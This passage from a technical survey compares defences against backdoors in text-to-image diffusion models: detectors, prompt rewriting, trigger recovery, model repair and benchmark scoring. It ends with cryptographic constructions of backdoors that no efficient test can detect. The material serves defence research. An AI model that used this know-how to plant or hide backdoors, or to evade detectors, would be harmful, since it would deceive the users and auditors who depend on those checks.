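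Against BadT2I, NDDL was 99.0% accurate with all three kinds of information and 63.5% accurate with attention alone. It worked best in the middle of the process and worst in the first 15 steps. This does not contradict the NaviT2I result, because NaviT2I compares two versions of a prompt at the same step, while NDDL looks for abnormal changes from one step to the next, which may take time to build up.

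### Changing the prompt

A defender can also rewrite every prompt slightly before it reaches the model, for example by using synonyms or changing the word order. Lin and colleagues include a defence of this kind, by Chew and colleagues (2024), in their benchmark. It needs no access to the weights, and it has no false-alarm rate because it flags no prompts. However, small changes in wording can alter the pictures, and this affects all users.

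How well prompt rewriting works depends on the trigger. Replacing look-alike characters with Latin letters would disable a Cyrillic "o", and a synonym can break up a fixed phrase. Li and colleagues note that rewriting often becomes less effective as triggers become more natural. The semantic attack SemBD is particularly hard to stop this way, because a rewrite that preserves the prompt's meaning will probably preserve the trigger too.

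UFID detects triggers by generating pictures from several versions of a prompt and flagging the prompt if the pictures are too similar. It works on a model that the defender can use but not inspect, but it requires several pictures per prompt and relies on trigger dominance. In the NDDL study, its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranged from 52.7% to 71.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Finding the trigger and repairing the model

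A defender usually has to identify the trigger before repairing a model. T2IShield splits a suspicious prompt in half, generates a picture from each half and keeps the half whose picture is similar enough to the full prompt's picture to pass a set threshold. It repeats this until one token is left. If neither half gives a similar picture, it treats the alarm as false. The search had an F1 score of 86.4% and took about 39 seconds per prompt, nearly three times as long as generating a picture. It suits backdoors that replace the whole picture, but could miss one that adds only a small patch or one whose trigger is split between the two halves.

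NDDL replaces each word with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "with", and checks whether the prompt's score falls. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* reports how often each method found every token of the trigger in Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
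| Several tokens | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Special character | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Sentence | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

All three had most difficulty with sentences, which fits the concern about checking one word at a time.

A defender who knows the trigger can edit the model to treat the trigger as an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues tested two existing editing methods on 16 triggers and measured how closely the repaired model's images matched those it would generate without the trigger.

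| Repair | Attack success rate | Similarity to the normal picture | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.52 | – |
| UCE, which edits cross-attention | 20% | 0.53 | 5 seconds |
| Refact, which edits the text encoder | 1% | 0.85 | 63 seconds |

UCE stopped most of the attacks but did not restore the normal pictures, so measuring only attack success would make it look much better than it was. It had no effect on three of the triggers, including "coffee".

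When Lin and colleagues tested T2IShield's repair, both attack success and clean accuracy fell to zero, according to their reported figures. If the figures are right, the repaired models no longer produced images that matched ordinary prompts. Lin and colleagues do not explain this result. It conflicts with the results for Refact, so it may come from a difference in how they applied the repair or from an error in the reported figures.

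Unlearning trains a model to respond normally despite the trigger, as in the fine-tuning test that quickly removed the BadT2I backdoor. Distillation can use a second copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher receives the prompt without the trigger, and the model being repaired learns to produce the same output when the trigger is present. Li and colleagues cite SKD-CAG and SAU as methods that weaken the link between trigger and target, and warn that changing a model's weights can lower image quality. Disabling the trigger may also leave other damage, as Chen and Zhu point out for altered text encoders.

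### Triggers in the noise

A trigger in the starting noise is easier to recover than one in the prompt, because a program can adjust the noise gradually. *Elijah* (An and colleagues, 2024) relies on a backdoored denoiser predicting part of the trigger along with the noise. The defender adds the same candidate trigger to many samples of random noise and averages the model's predictions. The random parts cancel, and if the candidate is right, a scaled copy of the trigger remains.

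Elijah adjusts the candidate trigger until it fits this pattern, then checks whether it makes the model produce unusually similar pictures. To remove the backdoor, the defender fine-tunes the model to treat noise with the trigger as ordinary noise. An and colleagues report close to 100% detection accuracy on hundreds of models.

*TERD* (Mo and colleagues, 2024) recovers the trigger with a formula that covers several attacks and can then check new noise for that trigger. Mo and colleagues report that it caught every triggered input without false alarms. Wang and colleagues' DisDet instead measures how far the starting noise departs from ordinary Gaussian noise. It detected nearly all triggered inputs with little computation.

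These high rates do not apply to text-to-image backdoors, because a trigger in the prompt leaves the noise unchanged. A service can also avoid noise attacks more easily, by generating all the starting noise itself with software it trusts so that users cannot insert a trigger into it.

### How BackdoorDM scores success

Researchers have often judged their own attacks in different ways. Some trained a separate classifier for each backdoor target, and others used a general image classifier whose categories did not match the target well. BackdoorDM, which Lin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, provides a common test for nine attacks and four defences.

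Their main judge is GPT-4o, which answers yes-or-no questions about each picture. In one example, the prompt asks for a furry cat in an orange suitcase, and the backdoor turns pictures black and white. For a picture made without the trigger, GPT-4o answers five questions:

1. Is there a cat?
2. Is it furry?
3. Is there a suitcase?
4. Is the suitcase orange?
5. Is the cat in the suitcase?

Four correct details out of five give a clean accuracy of 80%. For a picture made with the trigger, one question measures attack success by asking whether it is a black-and-white photo. Other questions check how much of the remaining content survived, except for the suitcase's colour, which a black-and-white picture cannot show.

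This method can compare patches, objects and styles on one scale. It also shows when an attack reaches its target by ruining the rest of the picture, as the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling did. But the scores depend on how well GPT-4o recognises what is in a picture.

BackdoorDM is less useful for ranking defences. Elijah and TERD work on triggers in the noise, while T2IShield and the textual defence work on triggers in prompts, so at most two of the four apply to the same attack. Even within each pair, one defence changes or checks the input and the other repairs the model.

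### Five detectors on the same attacks

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, published in September 2026, compares five detectors more directly by testing them against five attacks, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack. The prompts come from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users. The table shows accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

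| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| NDDL | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

NDDL and STEDF were nearly equal on the first three attacks, and NDDL's clearest advantage was on STEBA. Every other method did worst on that attack, including STEDF, which comes from the same paper. The results on SDXL were similar, with NDDL reaching 97.2% on STEBA and STEDF 83.3%.

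NDDL's designers ran this comparison, so the older detectors may not have had the best settings. T2IShield's accuracy on Rickrolling was 85.5% in this comparison, but the figures in its own paper imply 91% to 95%.

Accuracy also hides the false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts,

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{detection rate}+1-\text{false-alarm rate}\big)$$

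A detector with 99% accuracy could catch every trigger but flag 2% of clean prompts, or it could miss 2% of triggers and flag no clean prompts.

The tests on models with a transformer instead of a U-Net are more limited. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the only attack tested was Rickrolling. NDDL's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 98.2% for the same attack on version 1.5, and NaviT2I's was 83.8%, compared with 88.0%. UFID scored 42.2%, which is worse than guessing. On PixArt-α, another transformer model, NDDL scored 92.3%, NaviT2I 85.5% and UFID 52.5%. The study gives no results for T2IShield or STEDF on either model.

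These results suggest that some detectors still work on transformer models, but less well. The results do not cover FLUX, the base model for most of the adapters that Africa and colleagues collected.

BackdoorDM and the 2026 study both include the attacks BadT2I, EvilEdit and Rickrolling and the defence T2IShield. However, BackdoorDM tests T2IShield as a repair method and the 2026 study tests it as a detector, so neither result confirms the other. Both studies use published attacks, which defence designers can examine in advance. Attacks designed to evade a particular defence generally lower its detection rate.

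### False alarms when triggers are rare

In these tests, half of the prompts contain a trigger. Triggers would probably be much rarer in ordinary use, so a much larger proportion of alarms would be false.

Suppose a service receives 1 million prompts, 100 of which contain a trigger. Its detector catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct. In a test with 1,000 prompts of each kind, the same detector would raise 990 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct.

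In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts contain a trigger, the detection rate is $R$ and the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. A test with 1,000 clean prompts is too small to show a rate that low. Even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms per million prompts.

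Whether this matters depends on what the service does after an alarm. Refusing almost 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 99 triggered ones may be unacceptable, but running a second check on the flagged prompts could be practical. At T2IShield's speeds, searching them all for a trigger would take about 110 hours of computing time, compared with about 3,900 hours to generate the million pictures. The search also makes errors, so some false alarms would remain and some correct ones would be dismissed.

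Someone who uses a downloaded model privately may never type the trigger, and a prompt detector cannot find the backdoor until someone does. Months without an alarm are therefore little evidence that the model is clean.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The detectors work because the attacks in these tests leave traces. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that an attacker can build backdoored classifiers without any trace that a practical test could find. It gives two main constructions, which hide the backdoor from different kinds of tester.

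The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker takes any classifier $h$ and adds a signature check. Part of each input $x$ serves as a message $m(x)$ and another part as a possible signature $s(x)$:

$$\tilde{h}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } s(x) \text{ is a valid signature of } m(x)\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

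To use the backdoor, the attacker changes an input slightly so that it contains a valid signature. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored and clean classifiers differ. No efficient program can do this if the signature scheme is secure.

This guarantee holds against testers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Someone who inspects the network might notice the part that checks signatures. An attacker who cannot change the network's structure, as in BadNets, could not add that part.

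The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks whose first layer is made of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern and then trains the rest of the network honestly. The attacker can later use the pattern to change the network's answer by slightly altering the input. For one type of network, no efficient test can distinguish the attacker's numbers from honestly drawn ones if, as the proof assumes, a problem from lattice-based cryptography called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve.

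*Attack of the Tails* proves that backdoors are hard to detect in the worst case, but this leaves open whether the ones attackers actually build are easy to find. Goldwasser and colleagues go further by showing how to build backdoors that are hard to detect.

Their theorems concern classifiers, and the stronger guarantee does not cover the large trained networks in image generators. The idea behind the signature construction should extend to a generator, since a program could check part of a prompt for a signature before generating an image. The trigger would probably be a long, meaningless string, which a person might notice in a prompt even though no test of the model could find it beforehand.

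A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to a classifier's inputs, which can overwhelm the small changes that activate the backdoor. Rewriting a prompt could have a similar effect, because changing a single character would normally invalidate a signature.
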